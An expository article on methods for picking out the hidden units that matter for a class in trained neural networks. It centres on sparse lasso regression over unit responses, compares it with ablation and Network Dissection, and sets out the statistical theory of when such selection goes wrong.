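# Automatic selection of the internal features that matter for a class in a trained neural network

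## Which hidden units matter for a class, and what "matter" can mean

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "boat", "horse" or "bedroom". A neural network learns to do this from a large collection of labelled pictures. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, until most of its answers are right. What the network has learned about boats is then somewhere among its thousands of internal parts. Automatic selection methods try to find the parts that matter for each class and return a short list of them. How good the list is depends a great deal on what "matter" means, and it can mean at least three different things.

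### Inside a trained classifier

The network's first layer computes a set of numbers from the pixels, and each later layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before it. The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. All the layers before the last are hidden.

A unit is a filter (also called a channel) in a convolutional layer, or a neuron in a fully connected layer. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image, so its output is a map of numbers, high where the pattern occurs and low elsewhere. A neuron combines all the outputs of the previous layer into a single number. A unit's response, or activation, is the map or number it produces for one image. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) summarizes earlier work showing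 that units in the lower layers respond to textures and shapes, and units in the higher layers to dog heads or bicycle wheels.

VGG16, a widely studied network, has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The layer table in a master's thesis, *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016), lists two convolutional layers with 64 filters each, two with 128, three with 256 and six with 512, for a total of 4,224 filters. The fully connected layers add 8,192 hidden neurons. At one minute per filter, a person would need about seventy hours to look at all the filters, and the resulting catalogue would not single out the ones that matter for boats.

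Papers differ in what they call a "unit" or a "neuron". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts anything that gives a single number for an input as a unit, including weighted combinations of neurons. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" for a single weight, so a filter in the last layers of VGG16 contains 4,608 neurons.

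### Two older routes, and a proposal

Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017) set out to replace two ways of finding out what a network has learned. Their paper, *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019.

One way to find the hidden units that matter for a class is to visualise every filter in every layer, or a random sample of filters, and judge by eye what each one detects. This is slow in a deep network and leaves room for the researcher's bias.

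The other way is to match filters against images in which somebody has marked, pixel by pixel, where things such as sky, wheels or grass are. David Bau and four co-authors developed this in *Network Dissection* (2017), because visualisations reduce a network to images "which themselves must be interpreted". A later version, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), counts a filter as active wherever its response is in its own top 1 per cent. The score for a concept is the area where the active region and the concept overlap, divided by the total area the two cover, and each filter is labelled with its best match out of 1,825 concepts. In a VGG16 trained to recognise scenes, the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The method finds only annotated concepts,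 and marking pixels by hand is laborious, though by 2020 Bau and colleagues had a second network do the marking.

Oramas and colleagues proposed reusing the training labels, which give the class of each image but not where the object is in the picture. Feature selection, a statistical procedure that chooses a few useful variables out of many, then picks the units for each class.

The proposal rests on the hypothesis that only a small subset of a network's filters encodes features important for its task. Oramas and colleagues say earlier studies proved this, which seems too strong. Later evidence from Bau and colleagues supports the narrower claim that a few units can be enough for one class. They switched off 492 of the 512 filters in that last convolutional layer, keeping the 20 that mattered most for "ski resort". The network still distinguished ski resorts from other scenes with 77.7%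 accuracy, compared with 81.4% when intact and 50% for guessing. But its accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell from 53.3% to 2.1%. Different classes depend on different units, which is a reason to select units separately for each class.

### One word, three questions

Suppose a network has learned to recognise boats, and one of its filters responds to water. Does that filter matter for the class "boat"?

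Most photographs of boats contain water, so the water filter tends to respond more strongly to boat pictures than to others. The filter matters in the sense that it has predictive relevance, which means that its response helps predict whether an image belongs to the class. One can measure this without interfering with the network, by running the images through it, recording the responses and comparing them with the labels. A simple measure is class selectivity, which Zhou and colleagues took from earlier work. It is the unit's mean response to images of the class minus its mean response to all other images, divided by the sum of those two means. If the water filter averages 6 on boats and 2 on everything else, its selectivity for boats is 0.5. A value of 0 means that the two mean responses are equal, and 1 means that the unit responds only to that class.

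Selectivity evaluates each unit separately, whereas linear regression considers them together. Each training image has a list of responses, one number per unit (a filter's map must first be reduced to one number), and a target, which is 1 if the label is "boat" and 0 otherwise. The regression finds one weight per unit so that the weighted sum of the responses is as close as possible to the target over all the images. The sparse version that Oramas and colleagues use also caps the total size of the weights, which forces most of them to zero, and it selects the units whose weights are not zero. Whether the water filter is selected therefore depends on which other filters are in the pool. If one of them responds to hulls, the water filter may add little and get a weight of zero.

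This calculation does not involve the layers after the filter. The network may use the water filter for "beach" and "swimming pool" but give its response no weight in the score for "boat". Zhou and colleagues also measure the correlation between a unit's response and the probability that the network assigns to a class, but replacing the label with the network's own score does not solve the problem. If the network recognises boats by their hulls, its boat score will still go up on pictures with water in them, since those are the pictures with hulls.

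The network uses the filter for boats if changing the filter's response would change the score or the accuracy for "boat". This is called causal relevance, and testing it requires an intervention. The standard one is ablation, which means disabling a unit and measuring the effect. Bau and colleagues set the unit's output to zero, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and test again without retraining. Some researchers instead hold the response at its average. The choice matters because setting a water filter to zero everywhere puts it in the state that a picture without water would produce, while holding it at its average corresponds to a middling amount of water in every picture.

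A unit's measured importance also depends on whether one looks at overall accuracy or accuracy on a single class. In a network that Zhou and colleagues trained on 365 kinds of place, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23% and on "bedroom" by 15%. With 365 classes of equal size, a loss of 23 percentage points in one class lowers overall accuracy by about 0.06 of a point, so a unit can be vital to one class and barely affect overall accuracy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, when single units were ablated, some proved important for most classes, some for particular classes, and some not at all.

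Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, describe a real case close to the boat example. They compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on photographs from Pascal VOC 2007, a public benchmark with 20 object classes. A Fisher vector classifier is an older design that gathers statistics of small image patches into one long vector and applies a linear rule to it. The two did about equally well on "boat", with an average precision (a measure of how reliably a classifier ranks the boat pictures above the rest) of 77.20% for the network and 70.88% for the Fisher vector classifier. Heatmaps of the pixels that contributed to each score showed that the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the water below the boat, while the network relied mostly on the boat itself. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing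 What Machines Really Learn*, add a picture of a shipwreck on land. The network's heatmap still showed evidence for "boat" in the outline of the wreck, but the Fisher vector classifier classified the picture as "aeroplane".

So water predicted boats in those photographs regardless of the classifier, but only one of the two classifiers seems to have relied on it. This evidence is tentative because a heatmap is itself an estimate, it covers pixels rather than hidden units, and the shipwreck is a single picture. The evidence on horses from the same benchmark is firmer. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag in a lower corner. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as "horse". The network's output for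 the horse picture did not depend on the tag.

Predictive and causal relevance are still related. Zhou and colleagues ablated the units of their network one by one and found that ablating more selective units tended to reduce accuracy more on the class that suffered most, but to reduce overall accuracy less. Selectivity is therefore a fair indication of a unit's effect on particular classes, though it does not replace ablation.

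Causal relevance can itself be defined in more than one way. Chen and colleagues define the importance of a single weight in three ways and warn that these are not interchangeable: whether the weight ranks high both in size and in the accuracy lost without it, how far accuracy falls when the weight is altered, and whether the network can make up for the loss by retraining. At most about 25% of the top tenth of weights by size were also in the top tenth by effect on accuracy, compared with the 10% or so expected if the rankings were unrelated. When the largest weights were removed and the network was retrained, lasting damage remained only for a narrow band around the top 0.1%. These results concern single connections, but the same distinction applies to whole filters. For example, a network that loses its water filter may do worse on boats at first but recover fully with more training.

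The remaining question is what the unit responds to. In the example, the filter is assumed to respond to water. With a real filter, somebody has to find out what it responds to, and the candidates include water, ripples, reflections and anything blue in the lower half of the picture. Oikarinen and colleagues say that a good description should tell which inputs produce a high response and which do not. They imagine a neuron that responds to dogs and cats but to no other animal. "Animal" fits every picture that excites this neuron as well as "pet" does. Only pictures that don't excite it, such as those of bears and flamingos, can show that "pet" is the better description.

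A unit can respond to something that is not one of the network's classes. Bau and colleagues found a unit that locates aeroplanes, in a network trained only on scene labels such as "runway" and "hangar". On a different collection of images, a threshold on that unit's response separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. A selection method might list the unit under "hangar", which would not reveal that it responds to aeroplanes.

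### A whole class or a single picture

*FICNN* (Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2023), a survey of methods for looking inside convolutional networks, distinguishes model interpretation from model explanation. Model interpretation uses a trained model, its internal responses and its training data to determine what the model has learned, including which features of the data it encodes and which internal features are critical for its functioning. Model explanation concerns why the model gave a particular output for one input, which in practice means identifying the characteristics of the input that the model used. Other surveys call these two tasks global and local interpretability, or global and local explanation, and some use "interpretation" and "explanation" interchangeably.

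Boats show why interpreting a class and explaining a single prediction can give different answers. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that the wheelhouse is the good indicator for some ships, and the sails or the bow for others. Averaging the heatmaps of the individual predictions over all the ships leaves the centre of the image, which is correct as a summary but does not explain the prediction for any one picture. This problem does not arise in a linear model, where a feature has the same weight for every input, but a deep network can rely on different features in different pictures of one class. A list of units for "boat" is an interpretation in this sense, and may well include a unit for sails that will not activate on a picture of a tanker.

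The method of Oramas and colleagues covers both tasks. It selects the units for each class once, after the network is trained. For each new picture, it multiplies each selected unit's weight by the unit's response, takes the units with the largest products, and draws heatmaps for them. The survey, which José Oramas co-wrote, lists the method as VEBI, for "visual explanation by interpretation", and classifies it as class-specific and dependent only on image-level labels. According to the survey, neither VEBI nor any other class-specific method in its group guarantees that the resulting pictures will mean something to a person, so what a selected unit responds to is still unknown after the selection.

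The survey's definition of interpretation requires features that are "critical for model functioning", which is a causal requirement, whereas a regression on labels finds features that indicate the class. Oramas and colleagues describe the filters selected by their regression both as indicators for the class and as important for its prediction. They tested the second claim separately by ablating those filters.

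## Selecting units by sparse regression on the training labels

Oramas and colleagues fit one sparse regression per class, using the finished network's responses to all its training images.

### From responses to a list of filters

The regression takes one number per filter, so Oramas and colleagues replace each filter's map with its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values. A map with the values 3, 0, 0 and 4 becomes 5. The norm measures the strength of the response but not its location, so a wheel counts the same on the left of the picture as on the right.

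They then divide each norm by the sum of the norms in its layer, so that every layer's norms add up to 1 (L1 normalisation). This is meant to compensate for layers having different numbers of filters (VGG16, for example, has layers of 64 filters and layers of 512), but it also influences which layers the selected units come from.

Joining the lists from all the layers gives each image a single list of m responses, one for each unit in the candidate pool. The pool excludes the layers next to the output. In VGG-F, a smaller relative of VGG16, these are the last two layers, which hold the class scores and the probabilities computed from them. A network learns to make its "boat" score agree with the label "boat", so a regression with access to that score would select it and little else.

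The lists form the columns of a matrix X, which has m rows and one column for each of the N images. A second matrix, L, holds the labels. It has one row for each of the C classes and one column per image, with a 1 where the image belongs to the class and a 0 everywhere else. The unknowns are the weights W, with one column w_j for each class j. The method solves

minimise ‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖² subject to ‖w_j‖₁ ≤ μ for every class j.

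Each entry of XᵀW is a weighted sum of one image's responses, using the weights of one class. The first expression adds up the squared differences between these sums and the labels. The second is the budget, which limits the sum of the absolute weights for each class to at most μ. Since every class has its own column of weights and its own budget, the problem splits into C separate regressions, and the weights for "boat" do not depend on those for "horse". The spectral projected gradient algorithm finds the weights by repeatedly shifting them in a direction that reduces the error. Whenever they exceed the budget, it moves them to the nearest point within it.

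Each nonzero weight identifies a layer and a filter in that layer, and the method returns these pairs. Oramas and colleagues applied it to networks for handwritten digits, for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet (a large public collection of labelled photographs), for 13 kinds of cat from ImageNet, and for fashion photographs from 12 cities. With μ = 10 and all layers in the pool, they obtained between 46 and 248 filters per network. If these are counts of distinct filters, even the longest list has fewer filters than ImageNet has classes, so many ImageNet classes must share filters or have none.

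### Why the limit produces zeros

Suppose a pool has three filters whose responses are uncorrelated and equal in scale, and ordinary least squares, without a budget, gives them weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, for a total of 1.4. Moving a weight away from its least-squares value raises the error in proportion to the square of the distance moved, regardless of the other two weights.

With a budget of 1.25, the weights have to shrink by 0.15 in total. Taking 0.05 from each increases the error least and gives 0.85, 0.35 and 0.05. Equal cuts are best because each further cut to a weight increases the error more than the one before, and the increase depends on how much the weight has already been cut, not on its original size.

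With a budget of 0.9, the weights must shrink by a total of 0.5. Equal cuts of 0.167 would make the smallest weight negative, and its absolute value would still count toward the budget. The smallest weight is therefore cut by 0.1, to 0, and the other two by 0.2 each. The resulting weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0, and the error rises by 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.09 (in units of the filters' common scale). Shrinking all three weights by the same factor would also meet the budget, but no weight would be zero and the error would rise by 0.125.

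| Budget μ | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 1.4 or more | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Ridge regression instead limits the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks all the weights in this example in proportion. A limit of 0.245 gives weights of 0.45, 0.2 and 0.05, so no filter drops out. Real filters are correlated, which complicates the arithmetic, and sparse regression's choice between two filters that respond alike can be close to arbitrary.

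### From the list to pictures

The list contains only layer and filter numbers. To see what a selected filter responds to, Oramas and colleagues find the images in which it responds most strongly. In each image, they locate the strongest response and cut out the patch that produced that response. Then they average the top 100 patches.

The averages for the cat network show the dark head of a Siamese cat, the nose and mouth of a cougar, and the coats of the jaguar, leopard and tiger. Some show only background colours. Some averages for the network that guesses the city show bare or covered legs, and others show long dark hair.

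These are selected examples, and an average is sharp only if the patches line up. The method also works less well for neurons in fully connected layers, which contain most of the filters selected for ImageNet. Each of these neurons draws on the entire image, so there is no smaller patch to cut out. The averages also contain only pictures that excite the filter, so they cannot separate "pet" from "animal" in the example of Oikarinen and colleagues.

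For a new picture, the method draws heatmaps for the filters with the largest products of weight and response, using the weights for the class the network predicts. The response is a norm, so it can't be negative, and a filter with a negative weight, whose response is evidence against the class, never has a positive product. The heatmaps therefore normally leave out such filters, even though the regression selected them. Something missing from the picture can still be evidence for a class. For handwritten digits, some of the filters respond to a gap, such as the one that distinguishes a 2 from a 0.

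Oramas and colleagues draw a heatmap by sending the filter's response backwards through the network to the pixels, using guided backpropagation. The usual version leaves a grid pattern wherever a layer moves its filters across the image in steps of more than one position. To avoid this, they stretch the signal to the size it would have had with steps of one, then run the backward pass in steps of one. For an input 11 positions wide, filters 3 wide and steps of two, they stretch the signal from 5 positions to 9.

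Earlier studies had found that guided backpropagation tends to trace the edges in a picture regardless of the class. Oramas and colleagues checked for this by comparing heatmaps of the same cat picture for the predicted class and for other classes. The heatmaps highlighted different regions, presumably because each class has its own list of filters, but they tested this only on example pictures.

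### The same regression with attributes as targets

The regression comes from *On the Relationship between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks* by Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem (2015). They wanted to know whether a network trained only to recognise objects also learns attributes such as "furry", "wet" or "striped". They used AlexNet, which has five convolutional and three fully connected layers. Their regression targets were 25 attributes, with yes-or-no labels for 9,600 ImageNet pictures. Oramas and colleagues replaced these attributes with the network's own classes.

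Escorcia and colleagues treated every position in every map as a separate candidate instead of reducing the maps to norms. This gave about 660,000 responses per picture, and a filter could be selected at one position but not at the next. They also included the output layer among the candidates, which is reasonable when the targets are not the network's classes. There were almost 70 times as many unknown weights as pictures, so a regression without a sparsity constraint could reproduce almost any set of labels. The data filled more than 40 gigabytes of memory, and solving the problem took 45 minutes on average.

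In their first experiment, Escorcia and colleagues fitted the regression to all 9,600 pictures and measured how well it ranked those same pictures. They used the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a random picture with the attribute gets a higher score than a random picture without it. At μ = 10, with about 3,000 responses selected, the average AUC was 51%. This is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, though they call it "quite high".

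The AUC levelled off close to 100% at μ = 200, where the regression selected 1.2% of the responses. They take this as evidence that a small part of the network encodes each attribute. But 1.2% of the 660,000 responses is about 7,900, so the regression had about 7,900 weights to fit 9,600 pictures. With that many weights, a regression can closely fit almost any labels, so the near-perfect fit is weak evidence about the network.

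Their second experiment is much better evidence because it tests the regression on new pictures. They randomly divided the collection into five parts, using three for fitting, one for choosing μ and one for testing, and did this 15 times. For comparison, they trained support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier, separately on each of the two hidden fully connected layers (fc6 and fc7) and the output layer (fc8). The table gives the AUC in per cent.

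| Attributes | Sparse regression, all layers | fc6 only | fc7 only | fc8 only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 colours | 90.5 | 88.1 | 89.6 | 87.5 |
| 8 textures | 87.7 | 84.3 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| 2 patterns | 86.7 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 85.9 |
| 4 shapes | 88.8 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 89.0 |
| All 25 | 89.0 | 87.2 | 87.7 | 86.9 |

So the network carries information about attributes it never had to learn, and sparse regression can find it. The advantage over a single layer is small, at 1.3 to 2.1 points, and single layers did better for shapes. Escorcia and colleagues credit the convolutional layers for the gain. They may be right, but the two approaches use different types of classifier as well as different pools of units, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

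They also found that attributes which often occur together, such as "furry" and "brown", had similar weights. They suggest that the network may encode such attributes together for efficiency. A simpler explanation is that the regression cannot distinguish "furry" from "brown" well when most furry things in the pictures are brown. The same could happen with classes, such as "boat" and the water filter.

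### How large a budget, and whether to refit

Oramas and colleagues set μ to 10 for all their networks. They report that a larger budget adds more specialised filters, which help with rare examples of a class. They preferred a short list that applies to the class in general and takes little computation. The value 10 is meaningful only relative to the scale of the responses, since doubling all the responses has the same effect as doubling the budget. Escorcia and colleagues also used μ = 10 but scaled their responses differently, so their budget is different.

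One can instead choose the budget that gives the best predictions on validation images, as Escorcia and colleagues did for each attribute in their second experiment. This is sensible if the goal is prediction. If people will inspect the list of selected units, it may matter more that slightly different data would produce the same list.

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, used this second criterion to find the elements of BERT, a language model, that help to distinguish AI-written from human-written text. They selected from 9,216 elements, 768 from each of 12 layers. They used logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a class, with a penalty on the absolute weights in place of a budget. For each of six AI text generators, they fitted it 15 times on different parts of the data. They had chosen the penalty beforehand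 by comparing the lists of selected elements from different runs. They chose the value that gave the most overlap for the generator whose lists overlapped least, while keeping at least 50 elements in each list.

The runs selected 58 to 85 elements on average, depending on the generator, and 45 to 62 elements appeared in at least 12 of the 15 runs. The lists from two runs typically shared 67% to 76% of the elements that appeared in either, compared with less than 1% for random lists. This overlap is impressive, but somewhat less so than it looks, because the runs came from three rounds of five-fold cross-validation, and any two runs in the same round share three quarters of their training texts.

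The number of selected units can also be fixed in advance. In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) predicted the firing rates of neurons in macaque visual cortex from the responses of artificial networks. They adjusted the penalty until exactly k responses remained, with k between 5 and 1,000. In area V1, a network with random weights predicted nearly as well as a trained one only when the regression could use hundreds of responses. This supports keeping k small in general, because with enough units even an untrained network can predict quite well, and the regression then reveals little about what the network learned in training.

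Yerxa and colleagues also fitted the weights a second time, using ridge regression on the selected responses only, a method known as the relaxed lasso. The second fit is useful because the lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps. In the three-filter example, the budget of 0.9 removes the third filter but also lowers the other two weights from 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.2. Oramas and colleagues use the lowered weights as they are, and this can change which filter gets a heatmap. If the first filter's response to a picture is 1 and the second's is 3, the second filter has the larger product of weight and response with the original weights (1.2 against 0.9) but the smaller one with the lowered weights (0.6 against 0.7).

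Refitting also shows how much information the stable elements contain. Blicharz and Grunwald trained a new classifier on only these elements, and it classified 86.5% to 97.2% of the texts correctly, depending on the generator. A classifier with all 9,216 elements reached 90.5% to 98.8%. Every text was used in some of the selection runs, so a stricter test is to leave a whole family of generators out of the selection and then test on that family. Accuracy was then 76.3% to 93.7% with 91 to 125 selected elements, and 88.6% to 99.7% with all 9,216.

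### Detecting altered pictures

Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas (2020), in *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve ...*, used the lists to detect adversarial inputs, which are pictures altered, often imperceptibly, so that the network misclassifies them. An alteration that makes the network classify a horse as a car has to change the network's internal responses, so the units that indicate "car" are a natural place to look for signs of it.

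Granda and colleagues ran the selection twice for each class, once on normal pictures of the class and once on altered pictures that the network mistook for it. They then used the responses of the units on both lists to classify pictures as normal or altered with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They also changed the normalisation, using squared norms and dividing them by the L2 norm of the layer's list.

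On handwritten digits, the detector was at least 96.6% accurate against three kinds of attack, where guessing would give 50%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, its accuracy was 92.6% to 95.6% for two of the attacks and 87.9% to 89.2% for the third, the Carlini–Wagner attack. Against a stronger version of that attack, its best accuracy was 82%, compared with reported accuracies of 94% and 100% for two earlier detectors. None of the attackers knew about the detector. An attacker who did could try to avoid disturbing the units it monitors.

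Varying the budget among 10, 20 and 100 changed accuracy by less than 4 points when the detector received only the units for the predicted class, but by up to 16 points when it received the units for all classes at once.

How much the selection contributed is less clear. Units on only one of the two lists worked almost as well as units on both. Granda and colleagues plotted the responses of randomly chosen units and found that these did not separate normal from altered pictures, but they do not report the accuracy of a detector built on random units.

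### What the regression should predict, and from which layers

The second of those two selections uses the class that the network predicted, which is wrong for these pictures, where the original method uses the true label. Predictions could also be the target with ordinary pictures. The regression would then select units that go along with the answer "bedroom", including when that answer is wrong, rather than units that indicate actual bedrooms. This makes predictions the better target for understanding a network's errors.

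The two targets are nearly the same if the network is nearly always right, which is most likely on its training images. Oramas and colleagues use those images, and describe this as an advantage in a short summary of the method, *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Models Visually* (2019). However, a network may have partly memorised its training images, so a unit that indicates a class on them may do so less reliably on new ones. Running the regression on labelled images that the network has not seen would avoid this problem with little extra work.

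The selection also depends on which images are labeled 0 in the target. In the cat network, the images labeled 0 for "Siamese" all show other kinds of cat, so a unit that responds to cats in general is of little use to the regression. In a network for all of ImageNet, most of the images labeled 0 don't show cats, so the regression could select that unit.

*H-Neurons* (2025) deliberately uses this effect to find neurons in language models that are associated with hallucinations, meaning false answers stated as fact. The method is again logistic regression with a penalty on absolute weights. Only the answer words in hallucinated responses are labeled 1. The words labeled 0 include the answer words in correct responses, since otherwise the regression might select neurons that are active for any factual claim.

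*Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) explores whether the statistics of the hidden responses alone, without a target, are enough to identify an informative subset of neurons. Such a subset would describe the layer as a whole, so it would not show which units matter for "boat".

There are good reasons to include all layers in the selection. Escorcia and colleagues found that about 60% of the selected responses came from the top three layers, after correcting for layer size, but colours such as blue and orange depended more on the lower layers. Oramas and colleagues compared a pool of all layers with a pool of convolutional layers only, and removing the filters selected from all layers reduced the network's accuracy more. For two of their four networks, the convolutional pool produced a longer list of selected filters. They suggest that the pools may differ in how much redundant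 information they contain, or in what information they lack.

### Tests in place of a budget

None of these regressions provides an error rate. A filter can get a small weight by coincidence, and the list of selected filters doesn't show which ones did. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) introduces CUTTIE, which replaces the single regression with a series of statistical tests. It was developed for networks that read a DNA sequence and predict how accessible that sequence is in different cell types.

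CUTTIE first groups the units of a layer into a tree, with the whole layer at the top, clusters of units with correlated responses below it, and single units at the bottom. It then tests whether a cluster's responses contain information about the target that the rest of the layer lacks. To do so, it predicts both the target and the cluster's responses from the remaining units, and checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. It tests the parts of a cluster only if the cluster itself passes.

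The p-value threshold gets stricter further down the tree, where clusters are smaller. In a layer of 32 units with a permitted error rate of 5%, the whole layer needs a p-value of at most 0.05, a cluster of four 0.00625, and a single unit about 0.0016. This keeps the probability of any false selection in the layer at or below 5%, provided that the individual tests are valid and use data separate from those used to train the network and build the tree.

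The tests can use either the units' responses or relevance scores, which trace the network's output back to the units that contributed to it. CUTTIE finds units that carry information about the target when it uses responses, whether or not the network uses that information, and informative units that the network also relies on when it uses relevance scores. In a DNA network with 352 units in five convolutional layers, CUTTIE with relevance scores selected 112 units.

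That is almost a third of the network, so the list is not particularly short. Unlike a budget, which limits the list's length in advance, a test selects every unit whose effect it can detect, and more data makes weaker effects detectable. A unit that CUTTIE leaves out may therefore still be informative.

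## What statistical theory says about the units that regression selects

The limit on the summed absolute weights makes this regression a form of the lasso, and statisticians have worked out when the lasso selects the right variables. Their theorems assume that the target is a weighted sum of a few variables plus noise, and that every other variable has a true weight of exactly zero. Hidden units fit this assumption badly. The label "boat" is not computed from filter responses, and the best linear prediction from thousands of responses probably gives almost all of them a little weight. The theory is therefore mainly useful for its negative results. If the lasso selects the wrong variables even when the assumption holds and data are unlimited, there is no reason to expect it to do better inside a network.

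### When the lasso finds the right variables

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, gave a condition that nearly settles the question. Take one irrelevant variable and predict it from the relevant ones by ordinary regression. Reverse the sign of each coefficient that belongs to a variable with a negative true weight, then add up the coefficients. The sum must lie strictly between −1 and 1, and this must hold for every irrelevant variable. In symbols,

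|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1,

where C₁₁ contains the covariances among the relevant variables, C₂₁ those between irrelevant and relevant variables, and β₁ the true weights of the relevant ones. Zhao and Yu call this the irrepresentable condition, because the relevant variables must not represent an irrelevant one too fully.

Suppose that "boat" depends, without noise, on a hull filter and a sail filter. The two filters are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1 and a true weight of 1. A water filter has a true weight of 0 but a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. Regressing the water filter on the other two gives coefficients of 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, so the condition fails.

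With unlimited data and a budget of up to 0.5, the lasso selects only the water filter, the one irrelevant filter of the three, because it partly stands in for both of the others and so improves accuracy more per unit of budget. At a budget of 1, all three filters get a weight of 1/3. The water filter drops out only when the budget reaches 2, the sum of the true weights, which nobody knows in advance. If its correlations with the other two filters were 0.4 each, they would sum to 0.8, and the lasso would never select it.

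Zhao and Yu prove that if the condition holds with some margin, the probability that a suitable penalty selects exactly the right variables, with the right signs, approaches 1 as the data grow. With Gaussian noise and some further assumptions, this is true even if the number of candidate variables grows almost exponentially with the number of observations. For a fixed number of variables, they also prove that if the condition fails, even choosing the best penalty for each data set with hindsight does not reliably give the right selection.

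The condition can hold even when variables are correlated. If every pair has the same positive correlation, it holds for any correlation below 1, though the margin shrinks as the correlation or the number of relevant variables increases. It can fail when irrelevant variables correlate more strongly with the relevant ones than the relevant ones do with each other. Filters that respond to an object's usual surroundings are likely examples of such irrelevant variables. Nobody can check the condition for a real network, since that would require knowing which filters are relevant.

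Choosing the budget that gives the best predictions on validation images doesn't solve this. Zhao and Yu cite an earlier proof that the penalty that estimates the weights best does not reliably select the right variables, even when the variables are uncorrelated. Van Cutsem, Sardy and Ma (2025) point out in *Validation-Free Sparse Learning* that validation tends to choose too weak a penalty, which lets in irrelevant variables. They also cite a proof that false selections can appear early, when the lasso has selected only a few variables.

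### Two filters with the same response

Suppose two filters respond identically to every picture, and the best total weight for the pair is 0.8. The regression can give 0.8 to one filter and nothing to the other, 0.4 to each, or 0.7 and 0.1. All these splits produce the same predictions and use the same amount of the budget, so the selection depends on the algorithm. An algorithm that adjusts one weight at a time, starting from zero, gives the full 0.8 to whichever filter comes first in the list, while one that adjusts all the weights together gives the two filters equal shares.

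Exact duplicates are presumably rare, but near-duplicates cause much the same problem. The filter that fits the sampled pictures slightly better gets most of the weight, and a different sample could reverse the result. A filter may therefore have a weight of zero only because a similar filter was selected instead.

### A filter that cancels noise

The opposite mistake is to read a nonzero weight as evidence that a unit responds to something about the class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned neuroscientists against this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the two channels get equally large weights. A variable like the heartbeat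 channel is called a suppressor.

The same can happen with filters. Suppose filter 1 responds to hulls and glare, and filter 2 only to glare, which is equally common in pictures with and without boats. Filter 1 outputs s + d and filter 2 outputs d, where the hull signal s and the glare d are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If the target is s, a weight of 1 on filter 1 and −1 on filter 2 predicts it perfectly.

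If the weights are a and −b, the prediction is a·s + (a − b)·d, so the mean squared error is (1 − a)² + (a − b)². Under a budget a + b = μ, with μ between 1/3 and 2, the error is smallest at a = (1 + 2μ)/5 and b = (3μ − 1)/5. With a budget below 1/3, filter 1 gets all the weight.

| Budget μ | Weight of filter 1 | Weight of filter 2 | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.56 |
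| 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.05 |
| 2 or more | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The lasso selects filter 2 at every budget above 1/3, although filter 2's response carries no information about whether there is a boat. The irrepresentable condition does not prevent this, because filter 2 has a true weight of −1. By the theory's definition, filter 2 is therefore relevant and selecting it is a success.

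A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes differ only in channel 1, but noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Its output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 and 0.04 for channel 2 alone. Keeping only the units with the largest weights therefore wouldn't reliably remove suppressors.

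Haufe and colleagues propose replacing the weights with an activation pattern, which in its simplest form is the covariance of each channel with the model's output. For the perfect model in the glare example, the pattern is correctly 1 for filter 1 and 0 for filter 2. But a budget of μ = 1 leaves some glare in the output, which changes the pattern to 0.8 and 0.2. Taking the covariance with the label instead gives 1 and 0 whatever the budget, and this check is easy to run on any list of selected units.

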